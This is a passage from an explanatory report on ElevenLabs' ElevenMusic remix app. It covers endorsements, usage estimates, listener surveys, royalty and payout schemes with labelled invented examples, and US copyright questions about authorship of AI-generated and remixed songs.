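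Amy Stroup of Danger Twins, speaking as a songwriter, liked "how closely it mirrors the actual creative process", in which a writer starts with a lyric or a production idea, hears it take shape and can "invite others in". According to Jonas Group's *Amy Stroup (Danger Twins) featured on Eleven Album Vol. 2* (2026), the duo's "Thing of Beauty" was one of the tracks ready for remixing at launch, and Stroup has publishing and management deals with Jonas Group. Two of the four endorsements therefore came from the same business.

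Roahn Hylton, the album's executive producer, mostly praised the platform for leaving ownership with artists and writers "while creating new ways to monetize". That is an argument that ElevenMusic treats musicians fairly, which could be true even if no listener ever remixed a song.

The fourth defender, ElevenLabs' music strategy lead Derek Cournoyer, told Music Business Worldwide that the company wanted to give fans "a more active way to experience the music they love" and to create "a new gateway into DJing". Lucian Grainge, the chief executive of Universal, similarly said that AI in general could "deepen engagement between artists and fans" when he announced Universal's own deal with ElevenLabs in September.

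All five stand to gain if people believe this. They may still be right, and someone who manages artists presumably knows something about fans. But none of them offered numbers, and in April the app was only four weeks old, so there was little usage to measure.

### How many people use ElevenMusic

As of early December 2026, ElevenLabs appears not to have published how many users or remixes ElevenMusic has, or how often people play the remixes. The figures it does advertise are for other things, such as the 4,000 artists and the 14 million generated songs.

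The most useful figure would be the share of listeners who remix anything each month. The total number of remixes would be a poor substitute, since Carla may need three attempts to get one version she likes.

Outside estimates suggest a slow start. AppGoblin, a website that estimates app traffic, put ElevenLabs' iPhone app at about 1,600 installs and 469 monthly active users around June, with monthly revenue below $10,000. But the app was growing quickly, with more than half of the month's new installs coming in the latest week.

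These estimates are rough and leave out the website. The 1,600 installs are also less than half the number of artists ElevenLabs claimed were already on the platform in April. Either AppGoblin's estimate is much too low or most of those artists joined without using the iPhone app.

App Store ratings are a more reliable measure, since Apple counts them. ElevenMusic had 31 ratings around June. Suno's app had 158,000 in May, according to the App Store's *Suno* page. That is about 5,000 times as many, though Suno has had longer to collect them. Neither figure measures how many people remix, and ElevenMusic may look very different after the new models and editing tools it released over the summer and autumn.

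### Whether listeners want to remix

Most surveys have asked people how they feel about hearing AI music, not whether they would like to change a song themselves. The answers have not been encouraging for AI companies. *Consumer Survey Finds Increasing Discomfort With Generative AI in Music* (2026), from the entertainment data firm Luminate, reports that 44% of US consumers surveyed in September 2025 were less interested in music made with the help of generative AI, while 24% were more interested. Interest and comfort had both fallen since the survey's May wave.

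Luminate also asked about a use closer to remixing, AI that makes new music mimicking the sound or style of existing artists. People were least comfortable with this use, and young people's comfort with it had fallen further than with any other. In NPR's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026), Luminate analyst Schomer connected this discomfort to streaming services' plans to let fans alter songs with AI, saying the services faced "a potential uphill battle" to attract users.

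This worry is reasonable, but the two activities are different. Someone who objects to a stranger faking a Drake song might happily speed up a track by a singer who has invited people to do so. A person can also dislike listening to AI music but enjoy making a silly version of a favourite song for a friend's birthday.

The management consultancy Bain & Company is often on the optimistic side of this argument. Its report *In an AI Age, People Still Want the Radio Star* suggests that publishers and labels could offer apps for legally remixing clips of popular songs. Bain also surveyed US listeners and found 62% resistant to music created entirely by AI. Music AI, a company that sells AI audio tools, summarized the report in *Bain Report Finds Most Listeners Don't Want Purely AI Music*, and the full headline adds that listeners "love an AI remix". But the acceptance described in the summary's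 key points was for human artists who use AI to help with ideas, lyrics or the sound of an instrument, which is different from listeners altering an artist's finished song.

So the surveys don't settle the first prediction. They make it unlikely that most listeners want a Remix button, but ElevenLabs does not need most listeners to want one. The 24% who were more interested in AI music would amount to tens of millions of Americans. Sales will be better evidence than surveys, and some sales data may arrive soon. Spotify plans to launch its own tool for AI covers and remixes in early 2027 and is considering a price of $4 to $5 a month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026).

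### What people make on Suno and Udio

There is much better evidence that people will generate songs when software makes it easy. *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (Casini, Cros Vila et al., 2025) examines 101,953 songs that Suno and Udio users published between May and October 2024. The researchers collected the songs from the sites' public lists of new songs, used software to group the lyrics and prompts by meaning, and then listened to typical songs from the groups to check what they were about.

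Love was the most common theme, but the largest single cluster, with 854 songs, was worship music, mainly Christian and Muslim. Other users made songs for birthdays and family members, or about their pets, coffee, school, washing the dishes and the 2024 US election. The researchers describe this with a borrowed phrase, the "musicalization of everyday life". Nobody would have hired a band to record most of these songs, so in this sense the software did turn people who would otherwise have made nothing into participants.

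But these people mostly started from an event or feeling of their own. The Udio data give a rough idea of how often users start from an artist instead. Udio replaced the names of real musicians in users' requests with general descriptions and recorded the replacements. Casini and colleagues found 1,000 of them in 20,519 songs, or at most about one song in 20. The names covered 703 artists. The most common name, XXXTentacion, appeared only 26 times, compared with 19 for Drake and 18 for Taylor Swift.

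Naming an artist is a poor proxy for remixing one of the artist's songs, and some users may have known that the name would have no direct effect. Still, if people used these services mainly to rework their favourite artists' music, more of them would probably name artists.

There were also small signs of people building on shared material. One cluster of songs set Edgar Allan Poe's poem "The Raven" to music, apparently for a challenge that Suno users had organised themselves, and a number of sea shanties used the words of "The Wellerman". This is closer to what ElevenLabs has in mind, although nobody was becoming a fan of a new artist.

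The study covers only published songs, and users probably discard most of what they generate. Casini and colleagues also analysed what people made rather than what they played, so their data cannot show whether users listened to each other's songs.

Audiomack has made the boldest claim about remixing of any streaming service. It passed 50 million monthly users after growing 31% in 2025, and it credits this partly to human curation and partly to tools that let users "remix, reinterpret, and directly engage" with tracks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Audiomack tops 50 million monthly active users globally*. But Audiomack was also doing well in Africa, where it has topped the music app charts in many countries. Separating the effect of the remix tools from everything else would take an experiment, which the company could run by giving the tools to a random half of its new users.

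### Whether artists gain fans

ElevenLabs promised artists both more fans and closer ones. One way to test the claim about closeness would be to track whether people who remix an artist's song later play the artist's other songs, or buy a ticket, more often than similar people who only listened. ElevenLabs has at least the data on later plays but has not published it.

Public opinion may be an obstacle. In a poll of 9,000 people in eight countries for the streaming service Deezer, 69% thought fully AI-generated music threatened artists' livelihoods, and 67% feared that AI could reduce creativity in music (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). Fans who share these views may not see an AI remix as a way to support a singer, though they might feel differently if the singer had asked for remixes, as Danger Twins did.

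Most of the evidence about reach comes from the big streaming services, and it suggests that AI songs are much easier to publish than to get heard. *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) reports that a third of new uploads to Apple Music are synthetic but that they account for less than 0.5% of listening. *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds* (Kielty, 2026) gives a slightly higher share of new releases, but despite the headline, its figure includes AI-assisted music. Submitters had labelled about a third of these tracks as human-made.

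The gap between uploads and listening does not prove that people reject AI music when they hear it, because new songs by unknown people usually get few plays however they are made, and older songs dominate listening figures. Some of the uploads may also come from a small number of people who publish thousands of tracks to collect royalties, which would make the upload share a bad measure of how many people take part.

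In the Ipsos poll, 74% of streaming users did not think they had any fully AI-generated songs in their playlists, but according to Deezer's internal data, 57% of people do. One AI song among several hundred is enough to put a person in the 57%, so AI music could still be a tiny share of total listening. These figures also complicate the claim that listeners become participants, because they mean that a common way to encounter AI music is to hear it passively, without noticing that it is AI-generated.

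None of these services measured remixes separately, and a remix could do better than an average AI song if its source track was already popular. But then the original artist would be bringing listeners to the remixer. For Carla's reggae version to bring Dan new listeners, the people who like it have to find out that he wrote the ballad, and the app may not credit him. The download restriction that Mulliner announced limits the effect further, because Carla's version will mostly reach people who are already on ElevenMusic. The prediction that remixing extends an artist's reach is therefore the weakest of the four, at least for the app as ElevenLabs now runs it.

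### Is choosing a genre taking part?

Even if millions of people pressed Remix, a sceptic could object that choosing a genre such as "reggae" contributes very little to a piece of music. David Hill, a radio columnist for Barrett Media, is sympathetic to ElevenMusic but insists that generating music from a prompt is different from writing a song from experience, "even when the output sounds similar". Hill also points out that radio stations have long tried to turn listeners into participants with call-ins, requests and contests. Few people would call a listener a DJ for requesting a song, though that listener has in some sense taken part in the programme.

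How much people contribute varies widely. In Casini and colleagues' data, a typical prompt was about 80 characters long, roughly one short sentence. But only about a quarter of the Suno songs had a stored description from which the software had written the lyrics, and about 15% were instrumentals. Users had apparently supplied the lyrics for the rest, although some may have pasted them in from a chatbot. A few users included instructions in the lyrics for chord progressions or the exact length of a section. People who publish their songs have probably put more work into them than people who don't, so these figures may overstate how much the average user contributes.

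People also seem to care more about some parts of a song than others. *Decomposing the Associative Chain* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 194 people in China, most without formal musical training. Self-expression was a primary reason to make music for 62% of them. Respondents most wanted to choose the theme and shape the melody, and were more willing to leave gathering material and polishing to professionals. When asked for an idea they might give to an AI system, 61 people answered with a story, such as a journey in pursuit of their dreams, and 13 with musical parameters.

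ElevenLabs' own examples of remixing change the genre and tempo but leave the theme, and perhaps the tune, as someone else wrote them. A person who wants to tell a story would do better to start a new song. Some people enjoy remixing for other reasons, though, and Carla can type a story into the prompt box.

Whether she would feel that the result was hers is a separate question. The closest evidence from Wu and colleagues is about control. They ran two user studies, with 188 and 60 participants, of a system that helped people turn a story into music in stages, using simple audible qualities such as high or low and fast or slow. Participants expressed their ideas more clearly and felt more in control. That suggests people want more than one button, but feeling in control of the music is different from feeling that it is yours.

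In *From Daily Song to Daily Self* (2026), deaf and hard-of-hearing people used a generative system to write songs about their own lives. They replayed each song about three times, sang or hummed along, and chose particular songs when they felt anxious or missed someone. They clearly had some attachment to the music, even though a model had produced it. But the songs were about their own days, and the system adapted the vocals and instruments to each person's hearing, so the study isn't enough reason to expect the same attachment to a remix of a stranger's song.

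Cournoyer's remark about DJing suggests that a small first contribution may lead to bigger ones, which would be an answer to the objection. A teenager who changes a song to reggae may next want to change only the chorus, then write new words for it, and eventually learn to play an instrument. Many musicians started by copying other people's songs. ElevenMusic now has tools, such as Composer, for some of the later steps.

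The easy tool could also remove the reason to learn the hard one. A person who can get a finished reggae version in under a minute may be less inclined to spend a year learning the bass guitar. Finding out which happens more often would require following new remixers for several months and recording how many go on to write lyrics, edit sections or take up an instrument. ElevenLabs could do most of this with its own logs, because the simple and advanced tools are in the same app.

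The company's advertising addressed passive listeners in April, but has since moved towards people who already want to make songs. In November, White, who leads growth for ElevenMusic, described the app as "built around you as the songwriter" and meant for "musicians, hobbyists, and anyone with a song idea they want to hear". Remixing was still listed as a feature, but people who arrive with a song idea were not passive listeners before they used the app.

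## Who is paid when a song or a remix is streamed

ElevenLabs promised that ElevenMusic would bring artists an income and a closer connection with their fans. Users can publish original tracks or remixes and earn money when people listen. The songwriters whose work ElevenLabs used to train its model may also be paid, through a separate scheme that dates from August 2025.

### Songwriters whose work trained the model

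The songwriters who opted in to Kobalt's deal divide its royalty pool according to how many of their works ElevenLabs used for training. A source told Billboard that "digital proxies" then adjust the result for how popular the songs are on other platforms, but would not say which figures count. The simplest formula that fits this description is:

payment = P × (n × w) ÷ (the sum of n × w for all participants)

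P is the size of the pool, n is the number of a writer's works in the training data, and w is the average popularity weight of those works. Suppose the pool is $100,000 and only three writers take part. All the numbers here are invented:

| Writer | Songs (n) | Weight (w) | n × w | Payment | Payment without weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 10 | 8 | 80 | $40,000 | $5,000 |
| Farid | 50 | 1 | 50 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
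| Grace | 140 | 0.5 | 70 | $35,000 | $70,000 |

The weights move $35,000 from Grace, who wrote many obscure songs, to Eva, who wrote a few hits. Popularity is an odd measure of what a song contributed to a model, since the model may learn as much from an obscure song as from a famous one. But play counts are a practical substitute because they are easy to get and a song's contribution is hard to measure.

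The formula does not depend on what users generate. If a million people stream an AI song that sounds a lot like Grace's work, Grace gets no more than before unless the whole pool grows.

Under Kobalt's deal with ElevenLabs, compositions and recordings each get about half of the royalties, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Kobalt’s AI deal with Suno rival ElevenLabs guarantees publishing ‘parity’*. This split is better for songwriters than the one on streaming services, where compositions get only about a quarter. If a record company later negotiates better terms with ElevenLabs, Kobalt's terms automatically improve to match. The AI Musicpreneur reported that US music publishers obtained the same even split in template deals with Udio and Klay in June 2026.

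ElevenLabs has not disclosed the size of the pool or the revenue that funds it. At the April relaunch, Billboard could not establish whether the same payment structure would apply to the consumer app. Wieduwilt states that ElevenLabs trained ElevenMusic's model on music from Kobalt and Merlin. If so, the people who wrote that music contributed to every song the app generates, but it is unconfirmed whether they receive any of the app's revenue.

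### Earning from a published track

ElevenLabs said in a footnote to its launch post that users' earnings depend on "listener engagement, eligibility thresholds, and platform revenue", and left the details to its Creator Royalty Terms. Press coverage of the relaunch quoted no rate from those terms, and PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Opened a Music Store While Taylor Swift Lawyered Up* described the payout structure as undisclosed.

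The thresholds are better known. The AI Musicpreneur's *You can now earn from AI music legally*, a newsletter issue that named ElevenLabs as a partner, listed three conditions at the relaunch:

- a Pro subscription
- 11,000 lifetime streams on ElevenMusic
- 50 followers

Wieduwilt's guide gives the same three, with a screenshot of the app's upgrade window that sets "Reach 11K streams" as a goal. Once users meet all three, their pay depends on their share of all streams on the platform. Spotify's system is similar. A track with 1% of the streams typically gets 1% of that month's pool, according to Spotify's *Track monetization eligibility*. For ElevenMusic, the calculation would be roughly:

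payment = platform revenue × the fraction ElevenLabs pays out × (the user's streams ÷ all streams)

Users can count their own streams, but they cannot predict or check their payments because ElevenLabs has not announced any of the other numbers needed to calculate them. The value of a stream can also fall from one month to the next if other people's songs become more popular or revenue drops.

Artists' pay also depends on which streams count towards the total. Spotify excludes tracks below its threshold, so their share of the pool goes to the tracks above it. If ElevenMusic counts every stream, as Wieduwilt's phrase "total platform streams" suggests, ElevenLabs would keep the money for streams of artists who don't qualify.

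The company is more open about its audiobook app. According to ElevenLabs' *Who is eligible to receive ElevenReader payouts?*, an author earns $1.10 for every user who listens to at least 11 minutes of their work. Ten such listeners would earn the author $11, enough for a month of ElevenMusic Pro. A fixed rate is riskier for ElevenLabs, however, because the company has to pay it even when the app earns very little.

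### Who the thresholds exclude

Most people who publish a song will probably never get 11,000 streams. Spotify requires only 1,000 streams per track in 12 months, and Pfeifer, in *Spotify Requires Tracks To Accumulate 1,000 Streams Within a 12-Month Period*, still objected that this "hits the smallest artists the hardest". ElevenMusic appears to count all of an artist's tracks together, and the total never resets, which makes its threshold easier to reach. But its audience is far smaller than Spotify's. If the iPhone app had 469 monthly users around June, as AppGoblin estimated, each of them would have had to play an artist's songs about 23 times to reach 11,000 streams, or fewer if people also listened on the website. ElevenLabs has not said how many artists qualify.

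The AI Musicpreneur says ElevenLabs designed the threshold "to filter out spam, not effort". Spam is a problem for any service that pays for AI music, since one Pro subscriber can generate 400 songs a month. YouTube has gone further and stopped paying subscription royalties for fully AI-made songs, as Constantin (2026) reported in December in *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’*.

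A lifetime total is a rather weak spam filter. Someone who publishes 400 tracks and gets 28 plays on each has 11,200 streams, whereas on Spotify none of those tracks would earn anything. Spotify also requires a minimum number of different listeners and keeps that number secret so that cheats do not know what to aim for, while ElevenMusic publishes its targets. ElevenMusic's conditions work better against people who run many accounts, because every account needs its own subscription and 50 followers.

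### Recovering the Pro fee

To break even, a Pro subscriber has to earn $9.99 a month, or $7.99 a month on the annual plan. The rate per stream is undisclosed, so the number of streams needed is a guess. As an invented example, suppose ElevenMusic has revenue of $20,000 in a month, pays out half of it and counts two million streams. Then 1,000 streams would earn $5, and the subscriber would need 1,998 streams a month, or 1,598 on the annual plan. At $1 per 1,000 streams, the monthly subscriber would need 9,990.

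By default, ElevenLabs withholds 30% of what musicians outside the United States earn from American customers for US tax, though a tax treaty can reduce this. Without a treaty, a non-US subscriber with an entirely American audience would have to earn $14.27 to keep $9.99.

Most subscribers will probably not break even. Listening is free, so Pro subscriptions probably make up most of the app's revenue. As a group, subscribers can't get back more than they pay in unless ElevenLabs adds money from elsewhere. If it pays out half, the average subscriber would get back half the fee. The typical subscriber would get much less, because a few popular artists usually attract most of the streams.

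This matters less to people who want Pro for its other features. Wieduwilt advises everyone else to build an audience on the free plan and upgrade once their songs are getting streams.

### A remix streamed 1,000 times

Suppose Carla meets all three conditions, publishes her reggae version of Dan's ballad, and gets 1,000 streams. Under the invented figures above, the remix earns $5. ElevenLabs invites artists to earn from remixes as well as originals, so Carla can expect at least part of that $5, but the company has not announced a share for Dan.

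On 30 April, the day after the relaunch, someone introducing ElevenMusic on Product Hunt, a website for new products, asked how the royalty split for remixes worked and whether the original artist would "get a cut automatically". The question appears without an answer on hunted.space, which tracks Product Hunt launches.

| | What ElevenLabs or its partners have announced | What is undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
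| Carla, the remixer | She can earn from remixes if she meets the thresholds | Her rate, and whether she has to share it |
| Dan, who made the source track | Nothing for streams of the remix | Whether he gets any share |
| ElevenLabs | It collects Carla's subscription and keeps whatever revenue it does not pay out | The percentage it keeps |
| Songwriters in the training data | A share of a separate pool, which does not depend on streams of any particular song | The size of the pool, and whether ElevenMusic's revenue feeds it |

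Dan might still earn a little if ElevenLabs counts Carla's use of the Remix button as engagement with his ballad. According to the Product Hunt post, remixes feed the "engagement metrics" that determine earnings, but ElevenLabs does not define engagement in its launch post. Dan would also have to meet the thresholds himself. If he is on the free plan, he earns nothing even from his own version, while Carla may be earning from hers.

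Carla's remix could even cost Dan money, because both versions are paid from the same pool. Suppose his ballad gets 10,000 of the month's two million streams and earns $50. If remixes of everybody's songs doubled total streams without adding revenue, his 10,000 streams would earn $25. Remixing would have to attract enough new subscribers to double the pool for him to earn $50 again.

Other services handle this more simply. Deezer, for example, pays artists royalties on every stream of a fan's remix, according to *Deezer launches a remix tool that does not use AI* (Constantin, 2026). A fair share is harder to set with a generative model, because the reggae version may keep Dan's whole tune or only his mood. Chains of remixes make it harder still. If every remixer passed half of their earnings to the maker of the source track, and a techno remix of Carla's version earned $5, its maker would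 keep $2.50 and Carla and Dan would get $1.25 each. This rule is easy to apply, but Dan would get the same amount whether or not anyone could still recognise his song.

### The Marketplace's 25%

ElevenLabs publishes the seller's starting share in the Music Marketplace, which is 25%. The share will rise for active users, but ElevenLabs does not say by how much. If Ben paid $20 (an invented price) for a licence to Ana's guitar piece, Ana would get $5 before any fees and taxes. She would need 1,000 streams to earn the same on ElevenMusic, using the invented figures for that service.

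The 25% is not guaranteed either. Under the Marketplace Addendum, ElevenLabs calculates the seller's reward from factors it chooses, such as the buyer's subscription tier, and can adjust those factors "in its sole discretion".

Music Business Worldwide reported at the Marketplace's launch that creators would earn each time a paid subscriber remixed or licensed a track. Under ElevenLabs' rules, however, Ana receives a single payment before Ben remixes anything, even if nobody ever hears the result. Dan would be better off under this arrangement if people still wanted to remix his ballad. Ben needs music for his videos and can treat the licence as a business expense, but Carla was only curious how the song would sound as reggae.

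### The $11 million paid for voices

ElevenLabs cites the more than $11 million it has paid through its voice library as a precedent for paying musicians. None of that money was for music, but it shows that ElevenLabs can run a payment system at some scale. As Wieduwilt points out, ElevenMusic also inherits working tax forms and payouts, which many new platforms lack.

The total is much less useful to a musician who wants to know what to expect, because ElevenLabs doesn't say how many people shared it. It could have gone to 11,000 people averaging $1,000 each or to 110 people averaging $100,000.

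Voices also earn money differently from streamed songs, because they earn only when a paying subscriber uses them. One customer may use the same narrator's voice in videos for years. The Marketplace is somewhat similar, because buyers pay for the songs they use. On ElevenMusic, most listeners may pay nothing, and more plays by free users add no subscription revenue to share.

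## Who counts as the author of a remixed AI song

ElevenLabs decides by contract whom it pays for a song, but only a copyright owner can stop people outside that contract from copying it. In the United States, the copyright in a song initially belongs to its author.

### The human-authorship rule

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to establish that a machine could be an author. He applied to register a picture that his program, the Creativity Machine, had generated on its own, and named the program as the author. The U.S. Copyright Office refused. A federal court upheld the refusal in 2023, and an appeals court did the same in 2025, holding that every work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being". On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case, according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork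 copyright* (2026).

That ended *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on whether copyright requires a human author. It could still do so in another case, as the law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026).

Federal judges applied this rule before generative AI, refusing copyright in photographs that a monkey took and in a text that supposedly came from divine beings. In the second case, anyone could copy the messages themselves, but the book had a copyright as a compilation. Someone who assembles a song from generated pieces might hope for similar treatment.

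Thaler said he had played no part in making the picture, which made his case easy to decide. ElevenMusic users always do something, even if they only type a six-word prompt. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, wrote in March that neither the courts nor the Copyright Office had clearly said how much a person must contribute.

### What the Copyright Office accepts

The most detailed guidance is in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), published after the Office received more than 10,000 public comments on AI. Courts do not have to follow it, but the Office decides which works to register, and registration lets American owners enforce their rights in court.

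The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not make someone the author of the output, at least with the technology available in January 2025. It regards a prompt as a set of ideas, which copyright does not protect. To illustrate this, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The result matched much of the description, but the prompt had left the cat's breed, pose and expression to the software, which also added a human hand to hold the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat.

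A music prompt usually leaves even more to the model, since "slow country ballad, woman's voice" specifies no notes. The U.S. Copyright Office cited Udio's guide, which told users that the same text describes "an infinite number of possible audio tracks". Universal Music Group, which was then suing Udio, compared the user to someone who asks a musician friend for a pretty love song and then falsely claims to have co-written it.

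Revising a prompt many times does not make the user the author of the result. An association of Christian publishers argued that a person who keeps revising a prompt is like a painter who keeps dabbing at a canvas until it looks right. The Authors Guild compared it to spinning a roulette wheel. The Copyright Office sided with the Guild, because each new prompt produces another result to choose from without giving the user more control over how the model carries out the prompt. Law professor Daniel Gervais gave the example of a person who goes to a gallery looking for a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one, but did not paint it, however long the search took.

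People can hold copyright in their own work when it is still perceptible in an AI system's output. In 2023 the U.S. Copyright Office registered *Rose Enigma*, an image that the artist Kris Kashtanova made by giving an AI system a hand-drawn face with roses and asking for a realistic version. The registration covered the parts of the drawing that were still visible, such as the outline of the face and the placement of the leaves, but not the lighting or the realistic lips and petals. The Office refused to register *Suryast*, an image made by software that repainted the applicant's photograph in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office could not clearly see the photograph in the result.

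The same distinction should apply to music. If a user uploads a tune and the model turns it into a samba but keeps the tune, the user owns the tune in the samba. If the model keeps only the mood of the upload, the user probably owns nothing in the result.

People can also own the copyright in a creative arrangement of AI-generated material, or in substantial changes they make to it. The Copyright Office accepted a claim to a comic book in which a person had written the text and arranged it with AI-generated pictures, but the claim did not cover the individual pictures. Using AI only as an aid does not change a person's copyright, as when a songwriter asks a chatbot for ideas and then writes the song, or a singer uses Autotune.

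### Allen v. Perlmutter

The artist Jason Allen is challenging the Office's view of prompts in court. In 2022 he used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won first place at the Colorado State Fair, according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren’t Enough*. He told the Office that he had entered revisions and prompts at least 624 times, but declined to disclose specific prompts because he considered them confidential, according to Reed Smith's *How to Navigate the Distinction Between AI-Generated Material and AI-Assistive*. After generating the picture, he altered it in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software.

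The Office was willing to register Allen's own alterations if he disclaimed the image Midjourney generated. He wanted to register the whole picture, so the Office refused, and he sued in September 2024. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), government lawyers wrote that he likely could have obtained a registration if he had accepted that limit. They added that the Office had registered thousands of works made with AI, compared with the hundreds it had counted a year earlier.

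When Allen asked for judgment in August 2025, Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reported that he compares Midjourney to a camera. The comparison goes back to an 1884 Supreme Court case about a photograph of Oscar Wilde. A company that had copied the photograph argued that a machine had made it, but the Court disagreed because the photographer, Napoleon Sarony, had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, and drawn out the expression he wanted. The U.S. Copyright Office argues that Allen, who described what he wanted and picked the result he liked best, had no such control over what appeared in his picture.

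A law professor, Lee, filed a brief supporting Allen on whether people who write prompts are authors, according to Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler*.

Both sides have finished their written arguments, and the law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still pending on 28 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), and no ruling appears to have followed by early December. The ruling may be narrower than musicians would like. The judge has to decide whether the refusal was arbitrary or unlawful, and courts applying that standard usually defer to an agency's findings of fact. Allen could therefore lose without the judge saying how much control would have been enough.

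### Ana, Ben and Chloe

Section 103 of the US copyright statute protects only what a remixer adds, and no part of the remix that uses copyrighted material unlawfully.

Strictly speaking, a remix of a wholly AI-generated track is not a derivative work. The U.S. Copyright Office reasons that a derivative work must be based on a work of authorship, and a wholly AI-generated track is not one. But the Office uses derivative works as an analogy when it considers what a person added to AI material.

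Suppose Ana types "quiet guitar, rainy evening" and publishes the instrumental that ElevenMusic generates. Ben presses Remix and turns it into a bossa nova. Chloe writes lyrics and a vocal melody for Ben's version and records herself singing them over it.

Ana probably owns no copyright in her track. She supplied an idea, and the model wrote the notes and generated the sound, so neither the composition nor the recording has a human author. A long and inventive prompt could have its own copyright, but that would only let Ana stop people from copying its text.

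A stranger then copies Ana's track and releases it under another name. If Ana describes honestly how she made it, the Office will refuse to register it. She can still sue after a refusal, but she would have to convince a judge that four words made her an author. She could not honestly send the website a copyright takedown notice, because the notice has to assert that somebody's copyright is being infringed. The stranger has no copyright in the track either, so they cannot stop Ana from using it.

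Ben owns no copyright in the remix, because nobody can own bossa nova as a genre and the model determined how a bossa nova version of Ana's piece would sound. Copyright law did not require him to ask Ana's permission, since she had no copyright to license. Even if he had broken ElevenMusic's rules, section 103's ban on unlawful use would not apply, because it only covers copyrighted material.

Chloe owns the lyrics, the vocal melody and the recording of her voice. She can stop people from copying any of these, but she can't stop them from removing her voice and using the AI-generated bossa nova backing track. If she registers the song, she will have to disclaim that track, as the Copyright Office asked Allen to disclaim the image Midjourney generated.

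She probably cannot claim the combination as a creative arrangement. The U.S. Copyright Office generally will not register a compilation of only two or three elements, and it cites a congressional report that gives words and music as an example of too few. She would have a much better claim if she had cut the bossa nova into thirty pieces and built a new song from them.

Chloe's rights also depend on who wrote and sang the song. If she had written the words and had the model sing them to a tune it generated, she would own only the words. If she had also used one of the app's writing engines to generate the words, she would be in the same position as Ben.

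### The same chain from a song people wrote

Suppose instead that Ana wrote the guitar piece and its lyrics, then sang and recorded it herself. She owns both the composition and the recording, and nobody may adapt either without permission unless an exception applies. If Ana has signed with a publisher or a label, the permission may have to come from that company instead.

Ben now needs permission for his bossa nova remix, and on ElevenMusic he would presumably get it through the terms Ana accepted when she published. He still owns nothing in the result, because permission to make a remix does not make him the author of the new rhythm and instruments the model adds, which nobody owns. Ana's tune and words remain hers for as long as they are recognisable.

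Chloe needs Ana's permission too, because she is putting new words to Ana's song. Copyright law does not require her to get Ben's. If she replaces Ana's lyrics but keeps the tune, she owns her words and her recorded voice, while Ana owns the tune. Each would then need the other's agreement to license the whole song.

If Chloe never got permission, section 103 could deny her some of the copyright she would otherwise own. The House committee that reported on the 1976 Copyright Act gave two examples. An unauthorised translation of a novel gets no copyright at all, because every sentence draws on the novel. But the owner of a poetry anthology can still sue someone who copies the whole book, even if one poem was included without permission. Chloe's song falls between these examples. Her lyrics can be printed without Ana's tune, which is a reason to protect them, but the recording of her singing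 them uses the tune throughout.

| | If the model generated Ana's track | If Ana wrote and sang it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Probably nothing | Her composition and recording, and her tune and words wherever they survive |
| Ben | Nothing, and he needs no copyright permission | Nothing, and he needs permission |
| Chloe | Her lyrics, vocal melody and recorded voice | Her lyrics and recorded voice, if she has permission |
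| A stranger who copies Ben's version | Infringes nobody's copyright | Infringes Ana's |

The copyright in a song written by a person can stop applying after several remixes. If Ben's version keeps Ana's tune but a later remix takes only the relaxed mood of Ben's version, that remix may contain nothing of Ana's, and it would be as free to copy as a track generated from a prompt. Whether any of Ana's song remains depends on how the remix sounds, and listeners or judges could disagree.

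### What Ben would have to do to become an author

Suppose Ben does more than press a button. He divides the bossa nova into eight sections, rewrites the lyrics, generates several takes of the chorus and keeps the third, moves the bridge, and changes the instruments in the last verse. He could do all this in Composer, ElevenMusic's section editor, though perhaps not with another user's song.

There is a good argument that this makes Ben an author of the song. The US Supreme Court has said that even a slight amount of creativity is enough for copyright. Record producers have long chosen between takes and decided which instruments come in when, and people don't treat the recording equipment as the author. The U.S. Copyright Office considered a similar tool in Midjourney, which lets users select one part of a picture and regenerate only that part. It accepted that, unlike prompts alone, such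 tools can let a person control "the selection and placement of individual creative elements". The Office thinks the result should have copyright if it is original enough.

Law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag would go further. They told the Office that people should count as authors when their instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their own original conception. In 2023, a Beijing court similarly recognised a man as the author of an AI-generated image because he had chosen more than 150 prompts and then made further adjustments.

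The argument against Ben being an author is that eight small prompts are still prompts. He decides where the new chorus goes, but the model writes its melody, chords and rhythm. He has exact control over things like the key and the length of a section, but setting these involves little creativity. He can only request the parts of a song that people would most want to own, without controlling the result. Choosing the third take is also hard to distinguish from Allen's choice among Midjourney images. A studio producer chooses between takes too, but people performed them, so somebody is an author whether or not the producer is.

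Ben owns the lyrics he wrote, however much of the backing track is AI-generated. Copyright probably also protects his choice and order of sections if he made enough real decisions, but that protection would be thin. Someone could put his favourite chorus in a different song without copying his arrangement.

Rights in the lyrics alone would still be useful to Ben. A stranger who copies the whole track also copies his words, so he can object. Ana could have had the same protection if she had written a few original verses before generating her song. The stranger could still use an instrumental version.

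Tools that automate more of the work, such as the app's conversational assistant Muse, weaken a user's claim to authorship. The U.S. Copyright Office observed that users have even less control over the result when software rewrites their prompts before acting on them. It also said that future tools might give people enough control through prompts to make them authors, in which case it could reach a different conclusion.

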